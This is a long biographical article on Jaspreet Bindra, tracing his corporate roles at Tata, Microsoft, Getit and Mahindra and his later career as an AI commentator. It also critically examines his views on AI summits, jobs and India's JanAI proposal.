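# Jaspreet Bindra: from Indian corporate digital roles to AI commentator

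## Education and corporate career, 1987 to 2017

Jaspreet Bindra is an Indian business executive who writes about artificial intelligence for the business newspaper Mint and runs AI&Beyond, a company that teaches people to use AI. He came to the subject from management, where he had seen companies adopt earlier technologies. Between 1994 and 2017 he sold phone services, online advertising, game consoles and directory listings in India, and then helped a large Indian conglomerate adopt digital technology.

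Most details about these years come from Bindra himself, through interviews or biographies that he or his agents supplied. Trade papers reported several of his appointments at the time, and those reports are usually more reliable where the accounts disagree.

### Tata and Baazee

Bindra, the son of a police officer, followed what afaqs!, an Indian advertising and marketing trade publication, called the customary route of engineering and then management. According to SiliconIndia's *Solving the bigger puzzle* (2006), he has a degree in chemical engineering and an MBA from the Indian Institute of Foreign Trade, and won a national business quiz three times.

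In 1994 he joined the Tata Group, India's largest conglomerate, through Tata Administrative Services (TAS), which recruits future managers and rotates them across the group's companies. According to afaqs!, the programme accepted five of 11,000 applicants that year. Tata was then moving into telecoms, and Bindra went to Hyderabad to join Tata Teleservices while it was still starting up. He spent three years there in sales and marketing. At 28, he also started and ran his first business for the company, a network of pay phones, managing a team who were all older than him.

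In 2000, during India's first internet boom, he left Tata to become chief operating officer of Baazee.com, an online marketplace where people could trade with one another. He has said more than once that he "ran away" from Tata. He told the interviewer Dave Kruse in Flyover Labs' *E42* (2016) that he was Baazee's third employee and that its office for the first month was a cyber café. He returned to Tata about a year later. eBay bought Baazee in 2004 and turned it into eBay India.

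Accounts of Bindra's year at Baazee differ. YoSuccess' *Jaspreet Bindra* (2015), an admiring career profile, says that Baazee was his own venture and that he decided to sell it to eBay for about $50 million. This cannot be right, because the same profile has him back at Tata in 2001, three years before the sale. SiliconIndia and Business Insider India's *Mahindra to enter eCommerce soon!* call him a co-founder, which is harder to rule out because the term can be used loosely at a company with three employees. But Sen's *Jaspreet Bindra joins GETIT Infoservices as CEO* describes him only as part of the start-up team, and a much later biography, the *Profile* (2023), says he was "briefly a part of the founding team". The dated evidence fits an early senior employee who stayed for about a year and left well before the sale to eBay.

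When Bindra returned to Tata, the group treated his year at a start-up as expertise and put him in charge of marketing and sales for Tata Internet, its internet access business. He oversaw the business's expansion into the state of Gujarat and worked on the purchase and integration of Hughes Telecom, which became Tata Teleservices (Maharashtra). In his last job at Tata, he ran the national postpaid mobile business, whose customers pay a bill after use instead of buying credit in advance. He also ran push-to-talk, a service that lets a mobile phone work like a walkie-talkie. In *Jaspreet Bindra quits Microsoft India*, Menon credited him with helping to make Tata the first operator in India to offer push-to-talk, while the later YoSuccess profile described Tata as the first in Asia.

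### Microsoft India

Bindra left Tata for Microsoft in 2006, though the afaqs! profile gives the year as 2005. Rediff's *Jaspreet Bindra is MSN India country manager* (2006) carried the company's announcement on 7 February, and Menon writes that Bindra started in March.

Bindra's part of MSN, Microsoft's consumer internet arm, covered the MSN portal and the Hotmail email service in India, with some search and mobile advertising. Most of its money came from advertisers. When he arrived, he said he aimed to get consumers using Microsoft's new Windows Live services, bring new advertisers online and look for business in the mobile market, according to *MSN India looks to drive ad revenue with new appointment*. Ravi Venkatesan, Microsoft India's chairman, said that India then had 39.5 million internet users and 72 million mobile phones, and that online advertising in the country had grown by 63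 per cent in the previous year.

Bindra told afaqs! that MSN India grew "about four-five times" in his two and a half years in charge. YoSuccess put the growth at 225 per cent, which would make the business a little over three times its starting size. Neither publication gave a source beyond Bindra or said what had grown. If the Indian market had kept growing at the rate Venkatesan quoted, it would have reached about 3.4 times its starting size over the same period. MSN India therefore roughly kept pace with the market if the lower figure is right, and outgrew it if the higher one is.

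In 2008 Bindra moved to the consumer and retail side of Microsoft India, as regional director for retail, entertainment and devices. The unit sold Xbox consoles and games, boxed software such as Windows and Office, and computer hardware. He has called the job his best up to that point. The company's planning and execution impressed him, and he told afaqs! that he had not done "even 2 per cent of that" in his other jobs. YoSuccess, without citing a source, credits him with making the unit profitable within 18 months and achieving sales above $45 million by the end of the 2011 financial year.

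Bindra resigned in February 2012, and his notice period ended on 31 March. He then took a year off, cycled around Kerala and spent time with Indian technology start-ups.

### Getit and AskMe

In early February 2013 Bindra became chief executive of Getit Infoservices, replacing its founder, Sidharth Gupta. Getit had begun in 1986 as a publisher of official telephone directories and yellow pages, and Bindra's job was to move its print customers online. By the time he arrived, it employed more than 1,000 people and, as Sen reported, also ran local search, classified advertising and an online marketplace for businesses.

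The largest event of Bindra's tenure at Getit came within weeks of his arrival, when the media company Network18 announced on 28 February that it was selling its directory business, Infomedia Yellow Pages, and a local search service called AskMe to Getit (exchange4media, *Astro's Getit buys Infomedia Yellow Pages & AskMe*, 2013). YoSuccess lists the purchase among Bindra's achievements, but a deal of that size rarely comes together in under a month, so he probably inherited it and had to make it profitable.

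In the interview *In a country like India non-digital never dies*, he told Sarkar how he meant to do that. Getit was strong in the southern states, Rajasthan and parts of the east, and Infomedia in the west and north, so together they covered most of the country. About 70 per cent of Getit's revenue was already digital, against 15 to 20 per cent of Infomedia's. Getit had reached that share by selling digital products to small businesses that had first bought print listings, and it could do the same with Infomedia's customers. He also said a bigger database would make Getit more useful to partners such as Google and Yahoo, whose Indian local search page it already powered.

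Bindra expected print to last at least another five to ten years alongside digital, and longer in smaller cities. He said Getit's business was to help small firms "get discovered by their customers", through search engines, websites, social media or mobile apps as much as directories, and he did not want people to think of it as a yellow-pages company. By his figures, India had about 30 million such firms, and all the local search companies together reached one million of them.

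Getit used a freemium model to reach the rest. Basic listings and searches were free, and the company charged for prominent placement and sales leads. Bindra expected three or four customers in every hundred to pay. He told India Digital Review in *We see mobility driving a lot of the global businesses* (2014) that by January 2014 Getit had more than six million small businesses in its database and that a third of its traffic came through its mobile site.

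Getit launched the AskMe mobile app under Bindra in July 2014. The name had belonged to a classifieds site since 2010, according to Zee Business' *AskMe.com latest e-tailer to shut shop; lays off over 4,000 employees*. The app combined local search with classifieds, deals, shopping and voice features, according to BestMediaInfo's *AskMe ropes in Ranbir Kapoor to launch 'BAPP of all Apps' campaign* (2014). The film star Ranbir Kapoor fronted the online advertisements, which drew half a million views in a day. Bindra said in afaqs!'s *AskMe* that the campaign was aimed at Indians aged 16 to 34.

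He resigned soon afterwards, about twenty months into the job. He told afaqs! that he had joined to turn a print company into an online one, and "we have done that". YoSuccess credited him with tripling revenue and putting the company "on a path to sustainable profitability" while cutting staff from 2,400 to 1,400.

Both financial claims look weak. When the companies merged, Bindra put their combined revenue at Rs 130-140 crore (a crore is ten million rupees) and his target at Rs 200 crore. Tripling the combined figure would have meant reaching about Rs 400 crore, twice his target. The revenue claim probably uses Getit's revenue alone as the baseline and counts the revenue it acquired with Infomedia as growth. The profit claim conflicts with a statement by AskMe's Malaysian owner, Astro, when AskMe collapsed in August 2016, nearly two years after Bindra had left and under a different chief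 executive. Astro said it had put in nearly $300 million since 2010 and that Getit had never made the business profitable, Business Standard reported. Astro was in a public dispute with AskMe's managers over unpaid wages and had reason to blame the company, but its account carries some weight because it had funded the business.

### Mahindra

Bindra's next full-time job was at the Mahindra Group, a conglomerate best known for tractors and sport utility vehicles, as senior vice president for digital innovation and e-commerce. He started in mid-July and reported to Anish Shah, the group's head of strategy, according to Inc42's *Mahindra Group Appoints Jaspreet Bindra As Senior Vice President*.

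The year was almost certainly 2015. Shah himself joined Mahindra in 2014, according to the World Economic Forum's *Anish Shah*, and Business Insider India's *Mahindra to hire 20 brilliant minds in a bid to go digital*, written shortly after Bindra's appointment, had Shah arriving "last year". In the Flyover Labs interview, published in July 2016, Bindra said he had been there a little less than a year. (Later in the same conversation he made it seven months, which fits nothing else.)

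Bindra's job was to build a small central team at Mahindra, a group with 200,000 employees. The team would work with the group's companies on their products, internal processes and marketing. The press had assumed more narrowly that the appointment meant Mahindra was about to open an online shop. The team's first two assignments were an e-commerce platform for the property business and a better customer experience at Club Mahindra, the holiday business. Shah wanted about twenty specialists in digital work, analytics and related fields, but a year later the team had only five or six people.

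Bindra told Flyover Labs how his small team was supposed to change the much larger Mahindra group. Each Mahindra company had its own board and made its own decisions, so the team chose four or five to begin with and worked with them one at a time. The team earned no revenue, and Bindra was content to keep its costs low. Nine times out of ten, he said, the idea came from the operating company, whose people knew their customers. His team then helped to find outside developers and build the app and the systems behind it, and stayed involved through branding and launch. He considered apps and better websites a superficial part of digital transformation, which means reorganising an established business around digital technology. For him, it was mainly about new business models and people able to run them.

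Mahindra Holidays, which runs Club Mahindra, was one of his two examples. It was profitable and well managed, but online home-rental services threatened it. The team was building an app that would guide customers to their resort, point out sights on the way and eventually unlock their room. Bindra was describing a plan, and no published results have been found.

His other example was Trringo, a tractor rental service. By Bindra's figures, India had about 25 million farmers and 5 million tractors, and the average tractor stood idle 90 per cent of the time. The tractor division had noticed this and proposed an Uber-like service for renting them out. Few of the intended customers owned smartphones, so an app alone would have failed. Trringo also took orders through a toll-free number and a call centre, and it needed a physical presence in the countryside.

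Mahindra set up its farm equipment rental business as a separate company, reasoning that people who make and sell tractors would struggle to run a rental business within their own division. Bindra sat on its board. Mahindra invested Rs 10 crore at the launch in March 2016, according to Business Standard's *Mahindra enters farm equipment rental biz*. Bindra expected the company to raise later funding from outside, as a start-up would.

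Rentals began in October 2016. Mahindra (2018) announced that by January 2018 Trringo had provided 100,000 hours of work through more than 100 franchised hubs in five states. That averages a little over two hours per hub per day, which understates how busy the hubs were because the network was still expanding. The total shows that farmers would use the service, but it is very small compared with the five million tractors Bindra had started from. Mahindra gave no figure for profit.

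Blockchain, the shared ledger of transactions on which bitcoin runs, was the technology that excited Bindra most in these years. When Kruse asked him about new technologies in 2016, he named AI and machine learning but moved on to blockchain, which he thought could "change the world like the Internet did". He had just been to a conference on it in New York. He admitted that he did not yet have one solid use for it at Mahindra, and was looking at financial services and supply chains. That November, Mahindra and IBM announced a project to build a blockchain system for supply-chain finance, as TelecomTV reported in *Mahindra and IBM to develop blockchain solution for supply chain finance*. Nearly a year later, Inamdar (2017) reported in *Mahindra bets on new engine to fuel growth* that the central digital team, by then 15 to 20 people, was still working on it.

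Inamdar's article also suggests that Bindra was not very close to AI at Mahindra. The vehicle business had connected several hundred factory machines to spot faults early, and was testing software that estimated from a customer's voice how likely they were to buy. Rahul Shandilya, the chief information officer, explained this work to Inamdar, and the article does not mention Bindra.

At a business conference in 2017, Bindra predicted that by 2020 software would handle all programmatic buying (the automated purchase of online advertising space) and machines would take over the mathematical side of marketing. He told Paul Writer's *Marketing 2020* that creativity would then matter more, and that marketers would need to learn AI skills or hire people who had them.

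In 2017, Mint and the business-software company SAP named Bindra the first "Digitalist of the Year". Entrepreneur India's *Jaspreet Bindra* gives the date, and several of his other biographies list the prize. No announcement by either sponsor has surfaced, but there is little reason to doubt the award, because the two companies ran an event together called the Mint Digitalist Forum, which Mint's *Deep understanding of client is key, says Bain & Company’s Rajan* (2018) reported. Mint also publishes his column, so the award is not entirely independent recognition of his work.

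Recent biographies, including Ashoka University's *Jaspreet Bindra* and one from his literary representatives, A Suitable Agency, call him Mahindra's former Group Chief Digital Officer. A chief digital officer is the executive responsible for bringing digital technology into a company's operations and products. That fairly describes Bindra's work, but it does not seem to have been his formal title. Mahindra hired him as a senior vice president, and in 2017 he was senior vice president for digital transformation. Thoughtworks' *Jaspreet Bindra*, written soon after he left, calls that post "equivalent to the Chief Digital Officer", and the 2023 *Profile* uses the same wording. However, Bindra was already calling himself the conglomerate's chief digital officer when he spoke to Kruse in 2016.

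The date he left Mahindra is less certain. The *Profile* dates the end of his corporate career to 2017, while Entrepreneur India places him at Mahindra until 2018. He stayed on as a digital adviser to the group after leaving his full-time job, which may explain the extra year.

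## Independent advice, a first book and study at Cambridge

Bindra probably left his full-time job at Mahindra in the spring of 2018. An IBM conference in Mumbai still billed him as a Mahindra senior vice president that February, according to his page on SpeakerHub, a speaker directory. In his biography on Thinkers360, a directory of business experts, he wrote that he began speaking professionally in April. By then or soon after, he founded Digital Matters, an advisory firm in Gurgaon, near Delhi.

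### Digital Matters and the advisory roles

The Thinkers360 biography dates from about early 2019 and gives the fullest account of what Digital Matters did. Bindra listed seven current assignments without naming a client. He was planning a mobile service for a hospitality company's customers, a new business for a property company, digital transformation at a vehicle maker, a new strategy for a software company, and a digital and data overhaul at an agricultural company. The other two assignments were a new blockchain business for a financial services company and a look at blockchain-based social networks for an industrial group. He did not mention AI, though the data work may have involved some.

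Some of these unnamed clients may well have been Mahindra companies, since Mahindra had holiday, property, vehicle and farm businesses and Bindra was still its digital adviser. If so, his independent practice began partly as a continuation of his old job.

He also took formal advisory posts. The software consultancy Thoughtworks signed him as a senior digital adviser soon after he left Mahindra. He advised the market research firm IDC and the Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body, on emerging technologies. His biographies give little beyond the titles, so it is unclear how much work these posts involved. A biography in Analytics India Magazine, written after he had finished his Cambridge degree, still listed him as a senior adviser to Thoughtworks India and Mahindra Holidays, and also named the accountancy firm PwC.

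His closest tie to AI in these years was with Findability Sciences, a Boston company that sells AI software to businesses. Bindra sat on its advisory board and later represented it as "Chief Tech Whisperer". Speaker Agency also gives this title as "Chief Evangelist", the technology industry's term for someone who promotes a company's products to customers. He would have learned in this role what businesses wanted from AI and what they misunderstood about it, but the job did not involve building the software.

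He spent the rest of his time speaking and teaching. By his own count, he gave more than 30 keynote speeches in roughly his first year. He also taught for Harvard Business School's corporate education arm and was scholar-in-residence at the Indian School of Business, according to Entrepreneur India.

### Blockchain before AI

In 2018 and 2019, Bindra would have seemed to clients to be a specialist in digital transformation and blockchain. An early biography from London Speaker Bureau's Asian branch lists seven speaking subjects, with AI last, and offers him for talks, workshops and consulting "on digital transformation and Blockchain". His TEDx talk in Chennai in July 2018 was about how blockchain could transform India.

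Besides talking about blockchain, Bindra ran the internet association's blockchain group, advised the Blockchained India community, invested in a few blockchain start-ups and, by his own account, built prototypes and products. None of his biographies identifies the products. He was also starting a company that would use blockchain to change how people work. By 2020 he was co-founder of UNQBE, which Entrepreneur India described as a "thought-leadership company" on the future of work, without mentioning blockchain. UNQBE may be the same venture without the blockchain element, and it has no known blockchain product.

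Demand partly explains Bindra's interest in blockchain. In a passage of his first book that Penguin published online, he wrote that chief executives had asked him more questions about it than about any other technology. But he also believed in it, telling Corporate Citizen's *Taming Technology*, which appeared no earlier than late 2020, that blockchain was his "passion" and "a very democratic technology as compared to AI". He reasoned that a shared ledger takes power away from whoever is at the centre of a system.

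### *The Tech Whisperer*

Penguin Random House published Bindra's *The Tech Whisperer* in September 2019. The 272-page book introduces digital transformation to business leaders and entrepreneurs, who need to know what a technology could do for their company but not how to build it.

Penguin credits Bindra as the only author of his first book. One agency's page appears to add a co-author, probably because someone confused it with a later book, *Winning with AI* (2025). Bindra said in *AI Literacy and the Future of Work in India* (Ranjan and Bindra, 2026), a podcast interview for the think tank Carnegie India, that he wrote the later book with his co-founder at AI&Beyond.

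In *The Tech Whisperer*, Bindra mainly argues that companies buy digital technology but neglect the transformation. He set out ten "commandments" for transformation and organised it around three Hindu gods, as Chavan (2023) explains in a review also called *The Tech Whisperer*. Brahma, the creator, stands for new business models; Vishnu, the preserver, for customer experience, which keeps a business alive; and Shiva, the destroyer, for people and culture, because a company has to give up old habits before it can take on new ones. Bindra thought this could be hardest for successful companies, which have the most to give up. Mahindra had acted on similar reasoning when it kept its tractor rental service separate from the division that sold tractors.

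He also believed that technology was decentralising business. In the conversation that Corporate Citizen published, he told Arun Kumar, the head of KPMG in India, that people had first traded directly with one another, and that leaders and institutions had then centralised everything. Data, algorithms and fast mobile networks, he said, now allowed a return to something like direct trade. This view is hard to reconcile with his wish for other companies to copy the culture of the five largest technology firms, which he called the "Five Horsemen of the Apocalypse" and expected to take over the world. These firms let millions of people trade, publish and advertise, but they control the rules and the data. Bindra was right that more people could take part in business, but he gave too little weight to who would own the systems they used.

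The first technology he covered was blockchain. He asked readers to imagine that everyone in a transaction held a copy of one shared ledger, and that a payment went through only when all the others had approved it. This description is simplified. Bitcoin, for example, does not need unanimous approval, because its users accept the valid version of the ledger with the most computing work behind it. He used bitcoin to explain who would pay to run such a ledger, since it rewards the people who maintain it with new coins. His Indian examples came mainly from the state of Andhra Pradesh, which was storing farmland records on a blockchain and experimenting with using one for vehicle histories and exam results. These projects showed that officials were interested, but it was still unclear whether a blockchain did these jobs better than an ordinary database.

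Bindra ranked AI with the wheel, the steam engine and the internet, and cited James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, which speculates that AI will become more intelligent than people and do all the inventing after that, according to Business Standard's *New book on digital transformation features chapter on AI written by AI* (2019). He was more reassuring in conversation with Kumar, where he said he preferred to read "AI" as "augmented" or "alternative" intelligence and hoped it would help with climate change, health and education.

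The book has two chapters on AI. Bindra wrote chapter twelve, and software from Findability Sciences produced the other, "AI on AI". He described the method in SpeakIn's *How Did An AI Write On AI In My Book*. The engineers connected a summarising program to a collection of openly available writing about AI. The program treated each sentence as a point in a network and linked sentences according to how much their content overlapped. Each link raised a sentence's score, and links from high-scoring sentences raised it more, much as Google's original search method ranked a web page by the pages that linked to it. The program then put the highest-scoring sentences in the chapter.

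The software picked out sentences that people had already written, rather than composing new text as ChatGPT does. Bindra acknowledged the limits, calling the chapter "a rudimentary hack" that had managed "a semblance of a chapter", and disclosed that he advised Findability. But he told the Press Trust of India, whose report Business Standard carried, that an AI writing a chapter on AI was, to his knowledge, a first in publishing history. He knew that AI programs had already produced whole books, so the claim rested on the choice of subject. The chapter worked better as publicity for the book and Findability than as a demonstration of machine authorship.

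Chavan's review could mislead readers about how much Bindra anticipated in the book. She lists five principles of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request) among the book's highlights. They include advice on products such as Jasper that did not exist in 2019, so they cannot come from the original edition. She wrote the review shortly before a conference where Bindra was to speak on generative AI, and she may have taken the principles from his talks.

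In 2020 the Indian publisher Westland released Bindra's second book, *The Immune Organisation*, a short work for Amazon on protecting companies from disruptions like Covid-19. He based a talk on it about seven ways to make a company "immune" with digital technology.

### Tech Whisperer Limited

Bindra named a British company, Tech Whisperer Limited, after his first book. The company dates from 31 August 2020, according to Endole's *Tech Whisperer Limited*, which republishes data from the UK company register. The Org, a directory of company staff, lists April 2018 as the date he founded it. The register is more reliable, and the earlier date is probably when he began working independently.

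The company sells advice and consulting on digital transformation, AI, blockchain and the future of work, according to Ashoka University, where he teaches. He described Digital Matters in almost the same words. For a time he ran both companies, the British one from Cambridge and the Indian one from Gurgaon. Some later biographies mention only the British company.

The business is very small, with one director and one employee, according to Endole. Its net assets were about £295,000 in March 2025, some £50,000 more than a year earlier. It does not publish its turnover. Its first registered office was an accountant's address in Cambridge, and the office moved to Harrow, in north-west London, in February 2023. Bindra's biographies continued to place the company in Cambridge after the move.

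### The Cambridge master's

The University of Cambridge announced its master's degree in AI ethics and society as the first in the UK on the responsible use of AI. The university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence leads the course with the Institute of Continuing Education. The two-year part-time course was due to take its first students in October 2021, according to Varsity's *University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*. Students would study mostly online and come to a Cambridge college for intensive week-long stays, so that they could keep their jobs.

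The course covered subjects ranging from machine learning and engineering to philosophy, law, policy and race theory. Stephen Cave, the centre's executive director, told Varsity that many risks from AI were "much more immediate than a robot revolt", and pointed to systems that worsened bias and injustice. Varsity's own examples were a program that marked down female job applicants and facial recognition meant to identify potential criminals. The course was a change of direction for Bindra. His book had explained what AI could do for a company, and its most dramatic passage was about machines that outgrow their makers, whereas the course dealt with the people on whom companies and governments were already using AI.

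The course's students come from industry, government and charities, according to CSaP's *Dr Garfield Benjamin*, a Cambridge profile of one of the academics who lead it. Bindra had spent more than two decades in business by the time he took the course, and he later talked on a podcast for Mint about being a student so late in his career.

No Cambridge record of his cohort has been found, but he was almost certainly in the first. The *Profile* of 28 June 2023 says he had completed the degree. Someone who started a year later, in October 2022, would have been less than halfway through. Even for the first cohort, that completion date is slightly early, so he may have submitted his work and been waiting to receive the degree. The other biographies fit these dates, except one by India Speakers Bureau, which describes the degree as finished in one paragraph and under way in another.

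His dissertation could not be found either, and the best evidence of what he studied is a remark he made to Ranjan in 2026. They were discussing surveys in which Indians show little concern about AI ethics. Bindra attributed this partly to economics and partly to culture, and said he had "looked a lot into the cultural part", especially on privacy, in his work at Cambridge. He did not say whether this was for his dissertation or a shorter piece, what evidence he used or what he concluded.

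OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Bindra was still studying. Companies suddenly wanted someone to explain generative AI to them, and his list of talks changed accordingly. A later London Speaker Bureau page, written while he was completing the degree, lists twelve talks. The first four are about generative AI, including one on its ethics, and the tenth is about blockchain.

His account of his past also changed. The India Speakers Bureau biography calls him India's leading thinker on AI and says that he had "worked with AI at Microsoft, Findability Sciences and as a CDO at Mahindra". The Findability claim is accurate, but the Microsoft one is hard to believe given the jobs he held there, and at Mahindra he had been much more interested in blockchain than in AI.

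## The Mint column and his views on AI

Bindra's most regular writing on AI is his column in Mint. It is unclear when it began, but by the end of 2024 it was probably appearing every two weeks. On the social network Bluesky, he announced columns for Friday 6 December 2024, 31 January 2025 and 14 February, and another appeared on 11 April. The gaps between these dates are all multiples of two weeks.

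He had earlier written for Mint about quantum computing. Inside Quantum Technology's *The ‘Tech Whisperer’ Discusses what Quantum Computing Could Mean for Society* praised his explanation as precise but non-technical. He argued that ordinary computers were reaching their limits while the world's data kept growing, and cautioned that nobody could yet list the uses of quantum machines, just as nobody had foreseen those of ordinary computers. In *The Paradox of Quantum Computing*, Bindra warned that quantum machines could break the encryption protecting most of the world's data. He wrote that replacing it would be expensive and difficult, but "we have no choice in the matter".

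By the winter of 2024-25 he was writing almost entirely about AI. He spread his predictions for 2025 over three columns, starting with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and people's relationship with AI. At the end of January he covered DeepSeek, the Chinese model whose release sent Nvidia's shares down sharply, and wrote on Bluesky that it had "probably changed the AI narrative forever". Two weeks later he drew on DeepSeek again to discuss what India should do about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. In March he asked why Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had started swearing at Indian users, and linked the episode to the Roman Empire.

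### Human control and catastrophic risk

In April 2025, Bindra (2025) admitted in *Being AI in the age of humans* that he had been "no less guilty" than others of telling people how to survive in an age of AI. He still thought people should cultivate curiosity, passion and connection, and not try to become more like machines. But he now argued that this was still the age of humans, and that the better question was how AI could learn to thrive among people on their terms. He wrote that humans build the models, find meaning in what they produce, draft the regulations and live with the mistakes, whereas "AI does none of this independently".

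Some of those four things are more likely than others to remain exclusive to people. Only people live with the consequences of a bad decision in the sense Bindra meant, and that is unlikely to change soon. But building models is a technical job, and AI can do more and more of it. The column therefore makes a good argument about who should be in charge, but a weaker one about who will be.

The same gap matters for the most serious worry about AI, that it could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. People who worry about this mostly agree that humans are in charge today. They fear that AI systems will become capable enough to act against human wishes, and pointing out that humans currently write the rules does not address that fear.

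On Mint's technology podcast, the host, Shouvik Das, talked with Bindra about whether generative AI could be a public good and whether AI "will one day kill us all". The written record does not give his answer. His other writing from the period mentions the possible danger from AI only briefly. In September 2023, *What should India's AI model look like?* (Bindra and Tiwari, 2023) listed "the looming threat of an AI superintelligence" among the public's worries, next to job losses, bias and plagiarism, and then moved on to a proposal for India. Bindra knew the argument, having cited a book on the danger in 2019, but he does not seem to have worked out a position on it in print.

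In *The 2026 Impact Summit could become the Bretton Woods of AI*, a column about the international AI summits, Bindra (2025) described a visit to Bletchley Park, where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War and where governments met in 2023 to discuss AI safety. He thought the 2023 meeting was right to raise the alarm, because AI might be the most powerful technology people had ever made and nobody agreed how to govern it. By the Paris summit, he wrote, the discussion had moved from philosophy to policy, but the United States and Britain declined to join the emerging consensus. He hoped that India, as the next host, could move the countries from alarm to practical results.

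His history of the summits was slightly wrong. He placed Paris six months after Bletchley, but the summit held then was in Seoul, and Paris came in February 2025. He also called New Delhi the third summit, but it was the fourth by Fortune's (2026) count.

The comparison to Bretton Woods in his title was also too hopeful. At that conference in 1944, the Allied countries agreed rules for exchange rates and founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 lasted five days, drew heads of state and the leaders of the largest technology companies, and ended with a declaration and what Fortune called a $200 billion boost. It was a success for India as a host and a place to invest, but it did not produce a set of rules with an institution to enforce them.

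### Jobs and workers

Bindra has written much more about work. In *'Winning with AI' Shows How to Harness the New Tech*, an extract from the 2025 book, Bindra and his co-author, Magazine, say that generative AI will affect work more than any other part of life. When he announced his December 2024 column, Bindra said, "AI will not take your jobs, but someone using AI could." He thought this was especially true of marketers, who would soon have to deal with a new "AI customer".

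The slogan is good advice for an individual, but it only addresses which workers will lose out, not how many. If one accountant using AI can do the work of three, two out of every three accountants may lose their jobs even if all of them learn to use it. Whether that happens depends on how much more accounting people buy once it is cheaper.

By his May 2026 interview with Carnegie India, Bindra was saying plainly that AI would destroy some jobs and that the change would be a "rupture". He expected office work to change first and manual work later, as robots improved. Software engineering was furthest along, he said, and he hardly knew a good engineer who did not use AI. Customer service had started to follow. He said banks and insurers were keen to use AI but regulation held them back, and that consulting firms faced something close to an existential threat. In other industries, he said,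 companies had bought AI tools that their employees barely used.

He still expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, citing India's experience with computers. When computers arrived in offices, he told Ranjan and Bindra's listeners, people protested in the streets and governments looked for ways to protect clerical jobs. Stenographers' jobs did disappear, he said, but computers also created India's IT industry, which brought more jobs and better pay. He concluded that governments should protect workers but let old jobs disappear, a principle he credited to a Swedish minister or trade unionist whose name he had forgotten. He expected workers to move into the new jobs by learning to use AI.

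The strongest objection to the analogy is that computers depended on human labour more than AI may. An office computer could store and sort records, but somebody had to write its software, adapt it to each company and fix it when it broke. Indian IT firms grew by doing that work for foreign clients at lower wages. AI can now write and repair software itself, so it may also do much of the new work it creates. If clients need fewer hours of human labour, India's lower wages matter less to them. Bindra calls AI a "cognitive technology", and its ability to do cognitive work is why the history of computers may be a poor guide to its effects.

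The analogy also fits badly with his principle of protecting workers. He did not claim that the stenographers became programmers, and most of them probably did not. Some people lost their jobs even though the economy gained jobs. Sweden can let jobs go partly because it supports people who are out of work and pays for retraining. Bindra's version relies mainly on workers to retrain themselves, which is much harder for a 50-year-old with a family than for a new graduate.

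At the New Delhi summit, the investor Vinod Khosla said that IT services and business process outsourcing (BPO), such as call centres and back-office work, could vanish within five years, according to DQINDIA's *Ashok Soota rebuts Vinod Khosla’s claim on IT services and BPO roles*. He expected AI-native services to replace traditional outsourcing by 2030. But he said that politics would affect the pace and that some countries would probably slow AI down, according to Business Today's *‘IT, BPO services will disappear in the next 5 yrs’* (2026). The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, according to IANS's *Indian IT firms to remain focused on profits rather than jobs*.

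Mohit Joshi, the chief executive of Tech Mahindra, an IT company in Bindra's old group, disagreed. He told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains would not immediately reduce headcount, because clients first had to spend three to five years modernising their systems and then keep investing in their data. He expected organisations to become more complex after that, and said demand for human labour would not go away. Ashok Soota, the founder of the IT firm Happiest Minds, published a reply to Khosla expressing concern about his remarks. *AI and Jobs*, a survey-based report from the Delhi economics institute ICRIER, has a subtitle that matches Bindra's view, *This Time Is No Different*.

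Most of these people have money at stake. Khosla invests in technology companies and Suleyman sells AI, while Joshi and Soota sell the services that AI is supposed to replace. The firms' behaviour is a more useful guide. On 13 May 2026, two weeks before Bindra's interview came out, Mint reported that more IT services firms were looking for new ways to charge clients because AI was doing a larger share of the software work. Charging by the hour had tied a firm's income to the number of people it employed. Once firms charge in other ways, they can grow without hiring, and the industry could do well while offering far fewer people a way into the middle class.

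There are signs of trouble in the wider job market too. In August, Mahajan, Sharma and Wadhwa (2026) wrote in *AI won’t create India’s jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* that educated young Indians faced a shortage of middle-skill jobs. They said the problem began before AI, so the technology is not to blame for all of it. The big American layoffs of early 2026 are also ambiguous as evidence that AI is replacing workers. Oracle, for example, planned to cut 20,000 to 30,000 jobs to pay for AI data centres, according to IANS, which does not show that AI was doing the work.

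So far, neither the collapse Khosla predicted nor the wave of new jobs implied by Bindra's analogy has happened. India's experience with computers is a fair reply to the claim that new technology always leaves people without work. It gives much less reason to think that the next jobs will come to India, or go to the people who lose their current ones.

### JanAI

Bindra's main proposal for India is JanAI, his term for AI for the people. He first set it out in the September 2023 article with Sudhir Tiwari of Thoughtworks, the consultancy he advised. They argued that large technology companies were leading AI in the United States, while in China companies were working with the government. They said India could take a third path by offering generative AI as a digital public good, as it had done with its digital public infrastructure, which includes the Aadhaar digital identity system and the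 UPI payments network.

Under their plan, the government, the IT industry and leading technical institutes would together build BharatLLM, a set of language models, as a new layer on top of those systems. The models would work in Indian languages and learn from the data those systems generate. Companies could adapt the models or build products on them through open connections, as start-ups had already done with payments.

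The comparison with payments, though attractive, leaves out the cost. One more transfer on an existing payments network costs almost nothing, but an AI model has to do a fair amount of computing for each answer, and its owner has to keep replacing it as better models appear. Bindra and Tiwari did not say who would pay for a billion people to use one. They likened a digital public good to clean air and defence, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, but computing power being used for one person is unavailable to anyone else.

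Their choice of training data is a bigger problem. The data would come from systems that handle identity, payments and welfare, so it could reveal a great deal about people who had never agreed to help train an AI. The authors said that India could build in safeguards based on its own ideas of collective privacy, which they contrasted with the West's focus on the individual. They did not explain what recourse this would give someone if a model disclosed something about them.

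Bindra kept promoting the idea in interviews, such as DQINDIA's *JanAI, not GenAI*, and in a March 2025 Business Today column, *India must build its own LLMs and apps*. In the column, he wrote that India needed unusual ideas to catch up with the two AI superpowers and had leapfrogged before. Others have also used the name, and may have picked it up from him or thought of it independently. Before the New Delhi summit, Madan Padaki and Arup Roychoudhury of the Head Held High Foundation used it in the Deccan Herald, without mentioning Bindra, for AI that is accessible, affordable, made in India and safe. They wanted 10,000 "AI-enabled enterprise villages" by 2030.

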